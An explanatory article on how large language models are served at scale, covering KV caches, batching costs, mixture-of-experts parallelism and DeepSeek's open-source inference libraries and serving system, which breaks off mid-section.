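# DeepInfer and DeepSeek's Earlier Open-Source Infrastructure Releases

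## How a large language model is served to millions of users

On 20 October 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software that runs its DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model for paying customers. Riley (2026) reports in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* that the code supports only that model, and that DeepSeek did not release the parts of its system that manage cached data and spread the load over machines. DeepSeek says a single cluster handles 155 trillion tokens a day, or about 1.8 billion a second.

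A token is the unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes and that customers pay for. Inference, or serving, is running a trained model to produce tokens on request. After training ends, inference costs continue to grow with every question users ask. DeepSeek wrote in its announcement of DeepInfer that the efficiency of the serving software directly determines what an AI service spends on computing and electricity, according to Global Times' English-language report, *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026).

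A trained model is a very large file of numbers with instructions for multiplying them. Serving it takes special software because it is hard to do the multiplication for a great many people at once without leaving expensive chips idle.

### One request, from text to text

When a customer pastes in a contract and asks for a summary, the service wraps the text in a template specific to the model. The template marks where the user's words begin and adds any standing instructions. ai.engineer's *Inference* explains that the request is this complete sequence, and the user's visible text may be a small part of it. A tokeniser then splits the sequence into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

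Now comes prefill, in which the model processes the whole input at once. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention part, which lets every token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward part, which treats each token separately. For attention, a layer computes three vectors per token: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of token i with the keys of all tokens j up to and including i, and mixes their values in proportion to the match:

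o_i = Σ a_ij · v_j, where a_ij is proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors, and the shares a_ij add up to one. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change as the text grows. The system therefore computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. Prefill fills this cache for the entire input and produces the first token of the answer.

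Decode produces the rest step by step. At each step the model takes the newest token, computes its three vectors, reads the cached keys and values of all earlier tokens, and produces the next token. That token's key and value are added to the cache at the following step. The loop runs until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Meanwhile, the service converts the tokens back into text and streams it to the customer.

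If the customer asks a follow-up question, the new request contains the whole conversation. A service that has kept the cache needs to process only the added text, which *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls append prefill. When requests from different customers begin with the same instructions, the service can also reuse the cache for those instructions, which engineers call prefix caching.

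The cache can be very large. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives its size for OPT, an older model with 13 billion parameters, as about 800 kilobytes per token (2 vectors × 5,120 numbers × 40 layers × 2 bytes), or 1.6 gigabytes for a text of 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives 890 bytes per token for a far larger model, counting only the part of the cache that grows with the text. The model also keeps a small window of recent tokens in more detail. A conversation of a million tokens, the longest V4.1-Flash accepts, therefore needs about 0.9 gigabytes of growing cache, compared with about 800 gigabytes at OPT's rate.

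### Two phases, two bottlenecks

A graphics processor (GPU) moves numbers from memory to its arithmetic units and calculates with them. It can do both at the same time, so the slower of the two determines its speed. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the Belgian chip research institute imec, estimates that the two take equal time on Nvidia's B200 chip at about 280 operations per byte moved. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes 1,365 operations per byte, well above that balance point, while multiplying one such matrix by a vector takes only one.

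Prefill multiplies matrices by matrices. The chip fetches each weight (each of the model's parameters) once and applies it to thousands of input tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed and engineers call the phase compute-bound. Decode for a single user multiplies matrices by vectors. The chip must fetch the weights again for every new token and does almost no arithmetic with each one, so decode is memory-bound, meaning the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory.

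The essay *How fast can an LLM go?* estimates the speed of a 70-billion-parameter model of the Llama 3 design, stored at one byte per parameter on two Nvidia H100 chips. Prefill of a 1,024-token prompt takes 37 milliseconds at best. On the same assumptions, generating 1,024 tokens for a single user takes about 10.6 seconds, nearly 300 times as long.

### What batching buys, and what it costs

Since every user needs the same weights, the obvious remedy is to fetch them once and use them for many people. In each decode step the chip then produces one token for every conversation in the batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a study for the research group Epoch, gives the simplest version of the arithmetic, for one chip and short texts:

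time per step = max( p·N / B , 2·N·b / C )

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, C the operations per second and b the number of users in the batch. The first term is the time needed to read the weights, which does not depend on b. Adding users slows nobody down until b reaches p·C / (2B), where the two terms are equal. Beyond that, everyone waits longer and the cost per token stops falling. For an H100 at one byte per parameter, the limit is about 295 users.

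This leaves out the KV cache, which users can't share unless their texts begin the same way. Including it changes the result. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the weights take up 69.3 gigabytes, each user's cache averages about 0.25 gigabytes, and the two chips together read 6,700 gigabytes a second. The essay calculates the case of 64 users, and the other rows below are derived from the same figures. The costs assume Erdil's price of $2 per GPU-hour (one graphics processor used for one hour) and cover only decode.

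| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | GPU cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6 GB | 10.4 ms | 96 | 96 | $11.53 |
| 64 | 85.4 GB | 12.7 ms | 78 | 5,018 | $0.22 |
| 256 | 133.7 GB | 20.0 ms | 50 | 12,800 | $0.09 |

Serving 64 users at once instead of one makes each answer about a fifth slower and each token more than fifty times cheaper. Going from 64 to 256 cuts the cost by a further 60% but reduces each user's speed by more than a third, so an operator has to choose between throughput, the tokens per second that the hardware produces, and latency, the time a user waits. These figures are theoretical limits. In the benchmarks the essay compares, real systems mostly reached between 20% and 50% of the theoretical performance, so real costs are two to five times higher.

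Long texts raise the cost per token again because each user's cache takes up more memory. At 100,000 tokens, which is ordinary for a coding agent (a program that calls the model repeatedly during a task), each user's cache in this example would grow to 16.4 gigabytes. Only five such caches fit beside the weights in the chips' 160 gigabytes, and the cost rises back to about $5 per million tokens. Much of DeepSeek's engineering since 2025 can be understood as an effort to bring this number down.

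Requests arrive at different times and need answers of different lengths. An operator who waited for each batch to fill, and then for its longest answer to finish, would lose most of the benefit of batching. Engines now use continuous batching, in which finished requests leave the batch after each step and new ones take their places. Kwon and colleagues point out that a new request then waits for one step instead of a whole batch.

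But a new request needs prefill, and a long prefill stalls every answer already being generated on the same chip. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) describes the result as unpredictable latency spikes. One remedy is to split the prefill into chunks and run them between decode steps. A more radical one is disaggregation, which runs prefill and decode on separate machines. *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) notes the drawback that the system must copy the KV cache from one machine to the other.

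### Mixture of experts

DeepSeek's models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, unlike the dense model described so far, in which every token passes through every parameter. An MoE model divides the feed-forward part of a layer into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Using fewer parameters reduces the arithmetic for each token. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main body but uses only 16 billion per token in decode and 8 billion in prefill.

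On a busy server the memory traffic shrinks much less, because different tokens in the batch go to different experts. If s is the number of experts divided by the number each token uses, and the router's choices were random, then a batch of b tokens would touch a share of

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

of all experts, as Erdil shows. Take s = 32. One token touches 3% of the experts, 32 tokens touch 64%, and 100 tokens touch 96%. At that point the chips read nearly the whole model at every step, yet each expert has only about three tokens to work on, which is close to the wasteful matrix-by-vector case again. To give every expert the 300 or so tokens that keep an H100's arithmetic units busy, the operator would need some 9,600 conversations in the same step. With the caches of the earlier example these would fill 2.4 terabytes, the memory of thirty H100s, before counting a single weight.

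Operators spread one copy of the model over many chips. In expert parallelism (EP), each chip holds a few of the experts, and EP64 means they are spread over 64 chips. Each MoE layer then requires two network exchanges, one to send each token to the chips that hold its chosen experts and one to return the results. Tensor parallelism, an older method, instead slices every matrix across all the chips, but its traffic keeps growing as chips are added. With expert parallelism, traffic depends on how many experts each token uses, so once there are more chips than that, adding chips increases traffic only slightly. Adding chips also moves more of the traffic from the fast links inside a machine to the slower ones between machines.

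In Erdil's model of the trade-off between speed and price, the efficient setup for DeepSeek-V3 is 54 GPUs with a batch of 247, compared with 8 GPUs for the dense Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek itself uses more GPUs. Riley reports that the smallest DeepInfer deployment the company describes as efficient has 64 GPUs for prefill and another 64 for decode. Anyone who hopes to match DeepSeek's costs therefore needs both the chips and enough simultaneous customers to keep every expert busy. A few popular experts can also delay the rest, because a layer is finished only when its most heavily loaded chip is finished.

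### The layers of the software

The work described above falls to several layers of software, each of which somebody can write, publish or withhold separately.

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Kernels | Small programs, tuned to a chip, that each perform one basic calculation, such as a matrix multiplication or attention over the cache |
| Communication | Moves tokens, results and cache entries between chips and between machines |
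| Engine | Forms the batches, schedules prefill and decode, allots memory, calls the kernels |
| Cache storage | Holds KV cache outside the GPU, in ordinary memory or on solid-state drives, for conversations that may resume |
| Load balancing | Sends requests to the machines with room for them and evens out the work among experts |
| API | Receives requests, turns them into tokens and back, streams the answer |

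DeepInfer combines kernels with an engine. DeepSeek published it alongside deepseek-recipe, which works at the API layer and converts between common request formats and the model's own token sequences. The code that DeepSeek withheld handles cache storage and load balancing. Some of the kernels come from separately named libraries. The V4.1-Flash report lists FlashMLA, DeepGEMM and TileKernels among others, and says most of the model's layers run as a sequence of only 15 kernels in prefill and 11 in decode.

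Modular's *Choosing the right inference framework* warns that "inference framework", "inference engine", "runtime" and "model server" can all mean the same product. Some products also cover more of the table than others. Modular, which sells such software, adds that most of these products lack routing between regions, automatic recovery when machines fail, and true scaling across many servers. A company with millions of users has to build or buy these features.

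### vLLM, SGLang and the meaning of "open"

vLLM is one of two open-source engines that come up throughout DeepSeek's story. It was developed by Kwon and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley. They found that earlier systems reserved one continuous stretch of memory per request, large enough for the longest possible answer. Most answers are short, and in their tests only 20% to 38% of the cache memory held real data. Their method, PagedAttention, borrows from how operating systems manage memory. It divides the cache into small blocks of equal size, allocates them as the text grows and places them wherever there is room. More requests fit in memory, so batches can be larger, and the team measured two to four times the throughput of the best existing systems at the same latency.

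SGLang followed within months. *SGLang* (2023) presents it as a framework for programs that call a model many times. Its best-known idea, RadixAttention, stores the caches of past requests in a tree organized by their opening text, so that a new request with the same beginning can reuse the cache for that part. SGLang can also constrain answers to a required format. The two engines have since adopted many of each other's features. Both support a wide range of models, whereas DeepInfer was released for one.

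Neither project supplies models. Those come from companies that publish open weights, which are parameters anyone may download, as DeepSeek does with V4.1-Flash. Weights don't include software for serving the model at scale. A general-purpose library can run them well enough for an experiment with one user. The table of batch sizes shows how much money can still be saved, since running the same weights on the same two chips costs $11.53 or 9 cents per million tokens, depending on how many people share them. *DeepSeek 宣布将内部推理框架 DeepInfer 开源* (杨, 2026) reports that DeepSeek made a similar point in its Chinese announcement, saying that the model sets the limits of what AI can do, while serving it on a very large scale at reasonable cost depends on a middle layer the public has long known little about.

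DeepSeek (Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research Co. Ltd.) is an AI developer in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded it in 2023, and its V3 and R1 models made it widely known abroad in early 2025. It gives away the weights of its main models and also sells access to them, so it competes with anyone who can run them more cheaply. DeepSeek disclosed in April 2025 that its own inference engine began as a modified copy of an early version of vLLM. It later wrote in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the inference framework for V4 "largely inherits from that of DeepSeek-V3", which suggests that it kept developing the same serving software through 2025 and 2026.

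## Open Source Week, February 2025: FlashMLA, DeepEP and DeepGEMM

DeepSeek began publishing its serving software twenty months before DeepInfer. On 24 February 2025 it started what it called Open-Source Week, promising to release five code repositories, one a day. DeepSeek (2025) described them as "humble building blocks of our online service" that had been "documented, deployed, and battle-tested in production".

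| Day | Release | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 February) | FlashMLA | Attention kernel for decode |
| 2 | DeepEP | Communication library for expert parallelism |
| 3 | DeepGEMM | Kernels for 8-bit matrix multiplication |
| 4 | DualPipe, EPLB, profiling data | Training schedule, load balancer for experts, recorded timings |
| 5 | 3FS, Smallpond | File system and a data-processing tool that runs on it |
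| 6 (1 March) | Overview of the V3 and R1 serving system | A document with production figures |

DeepSeek released eight repositories that week, plus the overview. FlashMLA, DeepEP and DeepGEMM belong to the two lowest layers of the software, kernels and communication. None of the releases was an engine, so users still needed a separate one.

DeepSeek released DeepGEMM under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. DeepEP has the same license, except for the parts that build on NVSHMEM, an Nvidia communication library with its own license. Outsiders couldn't check DeepSeek's claim that the code ran in production, but it is credible because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had described most of the same methods two months earlier.

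DeepSeek wrote all three libraries for a single model design, shared by V3 and R1, and a single chip, Nvidia's H800. The design has 61 layers and 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. The H800 is a variant of Nvidia's H100 with slower links to other chips. DeepSeek wrote much of DeepEP in response to the reduced bandwidth of NVLink, the connection between GPUs in the same machine. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nvidia cut this bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second "for regulatory compliance".

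### FlashMLA and the compressed cache

FlashMLA computes a layer's attention during decode. It depends on multi-head latent attention (MLA), a design DeepSeek has used since its V2 model to shrink the KV cache.

Large models run several copies of attention, called heads, in parallel within each layer. Each head has its own queries, keys and values. V3 has 128 heads, and each key and each value has 128 numbers, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

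MLA stores a summary instead. From the token's internal vector h, which has 7,168 numbers, the layer computes a much shorter vector c with 512 numbers. The keys and values of every head i can be recovered from it:

c = W_down · h

k_i = K_i · c,  v_i = V_i · c

Training adjusts the matrices W_down, K_i and V_i together, so it also determines which information c retains. The cache stores only c and a separate key of 64 numbers, which all heads share and which encodes the token's position. This takes 576 numbers per token per layer instead of 32,768.

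Rebuilding 128 keys and values for every earlier token at every step would be very expensive. A rearrangement avoids it:

q_i · (K_i c) = (K_iᵀ q_i) · c

On the left, the chip expands every cached entry before comparing it with the query, while on the right it transforms the query once and compares it directly with the compressed entries. The same rearrangement works for the values, since the chip can add up the weighted c vectors first and apply V_i once at the end. All 128 heads then read the same 576 numbers. Position has a separate key because the model encodes it by rotating vectors by an angle that varies by token, and a rotation between the query and K_i would prevent the rearrangement.

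The table below shows the savings. The first row follows from V3's dimensions, and the per-token figures in the other rows come from Zhao and colleagues. All figures are based on two bytes per number.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| V3, if it used ordinary attention | 4.0 MB (32,768 × 61 layers × 2 bytes) | 400 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 51.6 GB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 328 KB | 32.8 GB |
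| V3 with MLA | 70 KB (576 × 61 layers × 2 bytes) | 7.0 GB |

MLA makes V3's cache 57 times smaller than ordinary attention would, but that figure overstates its advantage over other models. Some, including Llama and Qwen, had already reduced their caches by letting groups of heads share keys and values. V3's cache is 7.3 times smaller than Llama's, or 3.6 times smaller per layer, since Llama has about twice as many layers. DeepSeek says the quality of the answers remains comparable to that of ordinary attention.

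Compression also increases the number of operations the chip does per byte it reads. In ordinary attention, each cached number serves one head, and the chip does about one operation per byte. With MLA, each 1,152-byte entry serves 128 heads, which takes 128 × (576 + 512) × 2 = 278,528 operations, or about 242 per byte. The figures behind Erdil's 295-user limit for the H100, whose arithmetic units are much the same as the H800's, imply a peak of about 990 trillion operations a second (TFLOPS) on 16-bit numbers and a balance point between arithmetic and memory near 295 operations per byte. Decode attention, which is normally memory-bound, therefore comes close to using the chip's full arithmetic capacity.

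Whether memory or arithmetic is the limit depends on the setup. If four GPUs divide the heads among them, as in the deployment described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each does only about 60 operations per byte and memory is the limit. If the model checks two tokens at once, the figure doubles and arithmetic becomes the limit. This is why DeepSeek published two speeds for FlashMLA on the H800, up to 3,000 gigabytes a second when memory is the limit and up to 580 TFLOPS when arithmetic is. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 1* gives the chip's peak memory bandwidth as 3,350 gigabytes a second, so the kernel reached 90% of it. The kernel also reached a little under 60% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed.

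FlashMLA reads a paged cache, a design Kwon and colleagues introduced with vLLM. Each page holds 64 tokens, about 74 kilobytes per layer, and the engine passes the kernel a table showing where each conversation's pages are. Conversations in a batch differ in length, so before the decode step the library calculates how to divide the reading among the chip's processors.

#### From V3 to V4.1

The first release of *FlashMLA* handled only 16-bit caches on Hopper, the chip generation that includes the H100 and H800. According to its documentation, a rewrite in April 2025 raised its speed on compute-bound workloads to 660 TFLOPS. In August, Nvidia contributed kernels for ordinary multi-head attention on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

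The largest change came in September 2025 with the V3.2 model, which introduced sparse attention. Until then each new token had been compared in full with every earlier one. V3.2 first gives each earlier token j a rough score for the current token i:

score_ij = Σ_h w_ih · max(0, q_ih · k_j)

Here q and k are small 8-bit vectors used only for scoring, and the weights w_ih set how much each scoring head h counts. Full attention then covers only the tokens with the highest scores. The computation for scoring still grows with the length of the text, but the heavier computation for full attention no longer does. A kernel in DeepGEMM computes the scores, and FlashMLA receives a list of the chosen tokens and reads only those.

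FlashMLA also gained an 8-bit cache format for sparse decoding. Each entry takes 656 bytes per layer instead of 1,152: 512 for the compressed vector, 16 for scaling factors and 128 for the position key, which stays at 16 bits for accuracy. The kernel converts the compressed part back to 16 bits before multiplying. It reaches 410 TFLOPS on the H800 but only 350 on the B200, a much faster Blackwell chip, and DeepSeek concedes that the B200 version "is not really optimized yet". Sparse prefill is faster, reaching 640 TFLOPS on the H800 and 1,450 on the B200.

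V4 also compresses the cache across tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* describes Compressed Sparse Attention, which merges the cache entries of several neighboring tokens into one and then selects among the merged entries. According to LMSYS (2026), the organization that hosts the SGLang project, some layers merge four tokens into each entry and select among the entries, while others merge 128 and read every entry. At a million tokens, the larger V4-Pro needs 10% of V3.2's cache, and V4-Flash needs 7%.

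According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the model uses a second version of this method in 38 of its 40 layers, while the first two layers attend only to a window of recent text. Its cache grows by 890 bytes per token, about 1/79 of V3's 70 kilobytes. FlashMLA has remained in use through these design changes. In V4, all heads still share each cached entry, which serves as both key and value, much as in V3. LMSYS lists FlashMLA among the kernels that SGLang used to serve V4 in April 2026.

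DeepSeek also links to ports for non-Nvidia chips from AMD and five Chinese companies: MetaX, Moore Threads, Hygon, Intellifusion and Iluvatar Corex.

### DeepEP and the exchange between chips

V3 has 256 experts in each of its 58 mixture-of-experts layers, and the router picks eight for every token. One further expert, which the developers call shared, processes all tokens. For a token with vector u, the layer computes

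output = u + S(u) + Σ g_i · E_i(u)

where S is the shared expert, the E_i are the eight chosen ones and the g_i are the weights that the router gives them.

Because the experts are on different chips, tokens have to be sent between chips. *Anatomy of a high-performance EP kernel*, an essay that credits DeepEP with setting the modern form of such software, uses an example with eight GPUs in two machines, 16 experts (two per GPU) and two chosen experts per token. If a token on GPU 0 needs experts 5 and 12, the token's vector is sent to GPU 2 in the same machine and GPU 6 in the other. This step is called dispatch. Each expert does its calculation, and in the combine step the results return to GPU 0, which adds them up using their weights. Every GPU does this for all its tokens at once, so data flows from all chips to all others, a pattern engineers call all-to-all.

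In V3, dispatch sends 7,168 one-byte numbers to each chosen expert, and combine returns 7,168 two-byte numbers from each. With eight chosen experts in each of 58 layers, a single token generates about 10 megabytes of traffic, not counting the shared expert.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how far this limits the speed of an answer. They assume that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time, that each token goes to nine experts including the shared one, and that each chip has a network card that moves 50 gigabytes a second:

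(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / 50 GB/s = 121 microseconds

The chips alternate between two half-batches, so each layer takes twice as long and 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds. This limits each user to 67 tokens a second, even if the calculation takes no time. With links of 900 gigabytes a second, as in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system, the limit would be about 1,200. Nobody had tested the second figure, but it shows how much a mixture-of-experts model's speed depends on the network.

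DeepSeek also adapted the model to the network. Each H800 exchanges data with other GPUs in its machine over NVLink at about 160 gigabytes a second, but with other machines over InfiniBand at only 50. DeepSeek therefore limited V3's router to sending each token to experts in at most four machines. The token crosses the network once per machine, and NVLink carries copies to the GPUs inside. Each token goes to eight experts, which could otherwise be in eight different machines, so the limit cuts the maximum number of crossings from eight to four. It also restricts which experts the model can combine, but this affects outside users of DeepEP only if their model follows the same rule.

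#### Why there are two sets of kernels

DeepSeek wrote separate kernels for prefill and decode because the exchange works under different conditions in each. Prefill moves thousands of tokens at once, so total volume matters. In decode, each chip has perhaps a hundred tokens and the messages are small, but every microsecond of delay recurs in every layer. The figures in the table come from the 2025 documentation of *DeepEP* and reflect some improvements made in the months after its release.

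| | High-throughput kernels | Low-latency kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Training and prefill | Decode |
| Tokens per batch in the test | 4,096 | 128 |
| Route | Over the network to the right machine, then over NVLink | Straight to the destination chip, mainly over the network |
| Memory for incoming tokens | Sized after a count | Reserved for the largest possible number |
| Result with 64 GPUs | 51 GB/s out, 50 GB/s back | 173 microseconds out, 314 back |

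The high-throughput kernels use the network card's full bandwidth, but they also occupy part of the GPU. When training V3, DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processors, called streaming multiprocessors, for forwarding data. The kernels also begin by counting how many tokens each GPU will receive, and the CPU has to wait for the count, though this delay hardly matters during a long prefill.

Waiting for a token count would matter a great deal in decode. Engines avoid delays there by recording the whole sequence of GPU operations once and replaying it without the CPU, which works only if no operation has to wait for a count. The low-latency kernels therefore reserve memory for the maximum number of tokens in advance. This takes much more memory, and DeepSeek recommends fewer than 256 tokens per GPU. The network cards also move the data in the background, so all 132 of the GPU's processors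 remain free for calculation.

Even so, communication takes 173 plus 314 microseconds in each of 58 layers, or 28 milliseconds per token. That would limit output to about 35 tokens a second even if computation took no time. An operator has to hide most of the delay by computing one half-batch while the other half's data is in transit. DeepEP supports this overlap but leaves the scheduling to the inference engine.

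Some of the speed came from using a read-only instruction to read data that other chips are changing, which Nvidia leaves undefined. This was much faster and gave correct results in tests on Hopper, and the developers added a switch to turn it off on chips where it fails. They also warned that the default settings suited DeepSeek's own cluster and advised other users to run the tuning tests on theirs. Outsiders needed similar hardware and some work to reach the published speeds.

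By April 2025, engineers at Tencent had made the library's high-throughput kernels up to 30% faster. Ant Group contributed experimental versions that free more of the chip's processors, and an AMD version followed.

DeepSeek largely rewrote DeepEP in spring 2026. BestHub's *DeepSeek Unveils Tile Kernels and DeepEP V2* reported the new version shortly before V4 appeared. It replaces the two sets of kernels with a single interface and runs on NCCL, Nvidia's standard communication library. In training a model like V3, it needs four to six of each GPU's processors where the old version used 24, according to the later documentation of DeepSeek's *DeepEP*. Peak speed rose by up to 30%, and the design allows for up to 2,048 GPUs, though DeepSeek published no measurements for large groups. The merger also made buffers larger and removed the low-latency mode that left every processor free.

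On Blackwell chips, the new version of DeepEP moves 726 gigabytes a second between eight GPUs over NVLink, compared with 153 for the old version on the H800. Most of that difference comes from the hardware.

### DeepGEMM and 8-bit arithmetic

Most of a model's arithmetic is general matrix multiplication, or GEMM. DeepGEMM does it with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory needed for the weights and in theory doubles the speed, to almost 2,000 TFLOPS on an H800.

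DeepSeek's eight-bit format uses one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the fraction. It can represent only eight values between 1 and 2: 1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on up to 1.875. Its largest number is 448, and near zero its values are about 0.002 apart.

The usual remedy is to multiply all values in a matrix by a scaling factor so that the largest becomes 448, then divide by that factor after the calculation. This works badly if a few values are far larger than the rest, which is common inside language models. In a matrix with one value of 1,000 and many around 0.01, scaling turns 0.01 into 0.00448, which the format rounds to 0.0039, an error of 13%. A value of 0.002 becomes zero.

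V3 uses many scaling factors instead of one. Each group of 128 consecutive numbers in a token's vector has its own factor, as does each 128-by-128 block of weights, so the outlier reduces precision only within its own group. In a group whose largest value is 0.02, the number 0.01 becomes 224, which the format represents exactly. The number 0.002 becomes 44.8, which the format rounds to 44, an error of less than 2%. A token's factors take four bytes for every 128 values, which adds about 3% to its size.

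#### The problem of adding up

On Hopper chips, 8-bit matrix multiplication also loses precision during addition. Each number in the result is a sum of thousands of products, but the tensor cores, the parts of the chip built for this work, keep only about 14 bits of the running total. A total near 1,000 can then change only in steps of about 0.06, so smaller contributions are lost. In a test with random matrices and sums of 4,096 products, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* found a maximum error of nearly 2%.

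DeepSeek's solution is to stop the tensor cores every 128 products. The kernel moves the partial sum to the chip's general-purpose units, known as CUDA cores, multiplies it by the scaling factors there, and adds it to a total with 32 bits:

result = Σ_g s_g · t_g · (sum of the 128 products in group g)

The factor s_g scales the token's values, and t_g scales the weights. The interval of 128 fits both needs because the scaling factors change at the same points. To avoid losing time, two groups of threads alternate, so that one multiplies on the tensor cores while the other moves its sums.

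To test how much accuracy 8-bit arithmetic loses, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, with about 16 and 230 billion parameters, in both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, differed by less than 0.25%. The comparison comes from the developers and concerns training, but it is a demanding test because errors can build up over a trillion tokens. V3 also keeps higher precision for attention, the router, normalization, and the first and last steps of the model.

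#### What the speed tests show

DeepSeek promised that *DeepGEMM* would reach "up to 1350+" TFLOPS on Hopper. The documentation for an early version gives results for all the matrix sizes that matter in serving V3. The two in the table below match parts of MLA. One computes the compressed vectors (2,112 = 1,536 for the query + 512 + 64), and the other merges the output of the 128 heads.

| Tokens | Matrix | TFLOPS | Memory traffic | Speed-up |
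|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7,168 × 2,112 | 206 | 1,688 GB/s | 2.7× |
| 4,096 | 7,168 × 2,112 | 1,058 | 527 GB/s | 1.1× |
| 64 | 16,384 × 7,168 | 336 | 2,668 GB/s | 1.4× |
| 128 | 16,384 × 7,168 | 645 | 2,604 GB/s | 1.4× |
| 4,096 | 16,384 × 7,168 | 1,358 | 343 GB/s | 1.2× |

The headline figure, about 69% of the chip's theoretical peak, is the best result in the test and applies to a prefill-sized batch. With 64 tokens, the same matrix runs at a quarter of that speed because the chip spends its time fetching weights. Doubling the batch from 64 to 128 tokens therefore nearly doubles the output with almost the same memory traffic.

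DeepSeek measured the speed-ups against its own earlier code, which it had built on Nvidia's CUTLASS library and describes as carefully optimized. The speed-ups are largest for small batches and only 10% to 20% for the experts' matrices. Two of the large-batch sizes showed no gain. The developers said the code ran poorly on some sizes and invited others to improve it.

DeepGEMM attracted attention because the core of its first version has only about 300 lines of code. It compiles each kernel when the program runs, so the code can be tailored to the exact matrix sizes. It also permits unusual block sizes, which can keep more processors busy. For example, dividing a 256 by 7,168 result matrix into blocks of 128 by 128 gives 112 pieces of work for 132 processors, leaving 20 idle. Blocks of 128 by 112 give 128 pieces, leaving four idle.

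Another improvement came from comparing the output of two versions of Nvidia's compiler. The newer version produced faster code, and the developers noticed that a single bit in certain instructions had changed. They wrote a script to change that bit and a related one in their own compiled kernels, which improved performance by more than 10% in some cases. They called their explanation of why this worked "just a guess". A later Nvidia compiler makes the change automatically, and DeepSeek removed the script in July 2025.

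According to DeepGEMM's 2026 documentation, the library's performance on the H800 rose to 1,550 TFLOPS, about 78% of the peak, in April 2025. DeepSeek added support for Blackwell in July. Blackwell handles scaling factors for small groups of numbers in hardware, a feature DeepSeek had asked chipmakers for in the V3 report. In September, DeepSeek added the scoring kernels for V3.2's sparse attention.

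In April 2026 DeepSeek added 4-bit weights and a kernel named Mega MoE. On GPUs connected by NVLink, the kernel runs an entire expert layer: dispatch, the first matrix multiplication, the activation function, the second matrix multiplication, and combine. It moves data for some tokens over NVLink while the tensor cores process others. In 2025 an engine had to call DeepEP and DeepGEMM in turn and arrange this overlap itself.

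## The March 2025 account of the V3 and R1 serving system

DeepSeek released the Open-Source Week libraries without instructions for combining them. On 1 March 2025, the sixth day, it added a short description of the system that used them to serve V3 and R1. DeepSeek's *Day 6* outlines the design and gives production figures for one day, but contains no code. The design was more useful to engineers elsewhere than the theoretical profit margin of 545%, with which the Chinese technology site 智东西 (2025) opened its report.

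### Separate groups for prefill and decode

DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separate groups of machines, and each group holds at least one copy of every expert. Each GPU also has its own copy of the attention layers and the shared expert, and computes attention only for the conversations assigned to it.

| | Prefill group | Decode group |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with eight H800s each | 4 | 18 |
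| Expert parallelism | EP32 | EP144 |
| Routed experts per GPU, in each layer | 9 | 2 |
| Shared expert per GPU | 1 | 1 |
| Memory for experts, per GPU | about 24 GB | about 7 GB |

The last row follows from vLLM's *expert parallel deployment*, which reports that one extra V3 expert per GPU uses about 2.4 gigabytes of memory over all layers.

Both groups have 288 places for experts in each layer (32 GPUs × 9 and 144 GPUs × 2), although V3 has only 256 routed experts. The other 32 places hold extra copies of popular experts. They also make a group of 144 GPUs possible, since 256 doesn't divide evenly by 144.

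Decode needs the larger group because each conversation contributes so few tokens. If a group has G GPUs with b tokens on each, and every token goes to 8 of 256 experts, the average expert receives

G × b × 8 / 256 = G × b / 32 tokens

DeepSeek's production figures imply about 88 conversations per GPU in decode. Each conversation contributes one token per step, so each expert receives about 400 tokens per step in a group of 144 GPUs, but only 88 in a group of 32. It takes about 300 to keep an H100 busy. Steps are also shorter in the larger group, because each GPU reads 7 gigabytes of expert weights instead of 24. In prefill, each GPU processes about 16,000 tokens at once, so every expert receives well over 300 tokens even in the group of 32.

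In December 2024, DeepSeek had described a much larger decode group of 320 GPUs, with one expert on each. DeepSeek did not explain the change.

Expert parallelism also strengthens the case for disaggregation. All GPUs in a group must exchange tokens at every expert layer, so a single long prefill would delay decode on the whole group, as vLLM notes in describing its own version of the design. A group of GPUs also can't use DeepEP's prefill and decode kernels at the same time, according to LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), which describes how the SGLang team rebuilt DeepSeek's system. By the time of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek had also separated image processing from prefill and decode.

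### Hiding communication behind computation

To keep its GPUs from sitting idle during dispatch and combine, DeepSeek splits each batch into two halves and alternates between them. In simplified form, one layer of prefill runs as follows:

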